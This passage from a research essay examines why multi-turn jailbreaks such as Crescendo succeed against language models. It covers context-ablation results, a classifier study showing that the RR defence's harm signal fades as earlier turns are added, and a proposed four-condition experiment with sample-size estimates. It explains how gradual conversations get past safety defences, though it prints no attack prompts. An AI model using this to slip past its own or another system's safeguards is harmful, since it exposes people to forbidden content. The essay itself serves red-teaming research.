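He and colleagues also tested how much successful attacks depended on context. They removed one earlier exchange at a time and generated a new final reply. The new reply was safe in 47.1% of cases, and the attack still worked in the other 52.9%. Evidently, many exchanges could be removed individually without stopping the attack.

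Chance may account for some of the 47.1%. If a final message works 70% of the time with the full history, 30% of reruns will fail even with nothing removed. Some deletions also make the last message unintelligible. If a reader ends by asking "And who gave it to her?", deleting the earlier exchange about the key leaves the chatbot unable to tell what the question refers to. The context is necessary here because it gives the question its meaning, but it may not have weakened any safeguard.

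In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) ran five successful Crescendo conversations by hand against Llama 3 8B with the RR defence, one of the four defences in Scale AI's study. They also trained a small classifier to recognize harmful replies from the model's internal activations. It was right more than 99% of the time on ordinary single exchanges.

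Next, they applied the classifier to the last reply of each Crescendo conversation, which contained the forbidden material. They kept the reply the same and varied how many earlier exchanges the model had in its context. As they added more of the conversation, the classifier generally labelled less of the reply as harmful. In most cases, the largest drop came from adding just one earlier exchange. This could explain why RR resists single prompts better than Crescendo attacks. Its developers trained it to disrupt the activations that harmful text produces in single exchanges, but the same text produces different activations after a Crescendo conversation.

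Dividing the conversation into turns hardly mattered. When Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted the whole conversation into one user message, the classifier gave nearly the same results, and the attack generally still worked. The effect therefore comes from the text before the final request, whoever wrote it. The pasted version is impractical as a single-prompt attack because the attacker would also have to write the model's replies. Five conversations with one small model are a narrow basis for a general explanation, and the classifier may have detected some difference other than harmfulness.

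### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive test would keep the attacking model, goals, target and number of replies per goal (say, 20) the same. It would vary only whether the attacker can read earlier replies and whether the target can see earlier messages.

| Condition | Attacker reads earlier replies | Target sees earlier messages |
|---|---|---|
| Blind retries | No | No |
| Informed retries | Yes | No |
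| Scripted conversation | No | Yes |
| Adaptive conversation | Yes | Yes |

The increase in the success rate of blind retries from the first reply to the twentieth would measure the effect of extra tries. Comparing informed retries with blind ones would show how much the attacker gains by reading replies, and comparing adaptive conversation with informed retries would show how much the target's memory adds. That memory could also make attacks less successful. In Jain and colleagues' contests, attackers won more often when they could see their earlier attempts, but less often when the defender could see them too.

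The judge should assess everything the attacker has collected for a goal, since the answer may be spread over several replies. People would need to label a sample from each condition to check that the judge is equally accurate on all four. Tasks that software can check, like those of Nellessen and Kachman, would avoid much of this work.

The experiment would also need more goals than most of these studies used. If informed retries reached 30% of goals and adaptive conversation reached 40%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 points with HarmBench's 159 goals, which is too wide to be confident that there is any effect. With 500 goals, it would be about 6 points. Allowing up to 20 replies per goal in each of four conditions would take at most 40,000 replies per model, which is practical for an automated test.

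The researchers could test whether attackers need the conversation at all by turning successful conversations into single prompts, as Ha and colleagues did, and running both forms equally often. If the single prompts worked but informed retries had rarely found any as good, the conversation would have been useful mainly for finding effective prompts. If the single prompts failed, the model's own replies or the gradual approach must have contributed something that the attacker's messages alone could not. The answer could differ between Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-OSS 20B, so the test should include at least those two.
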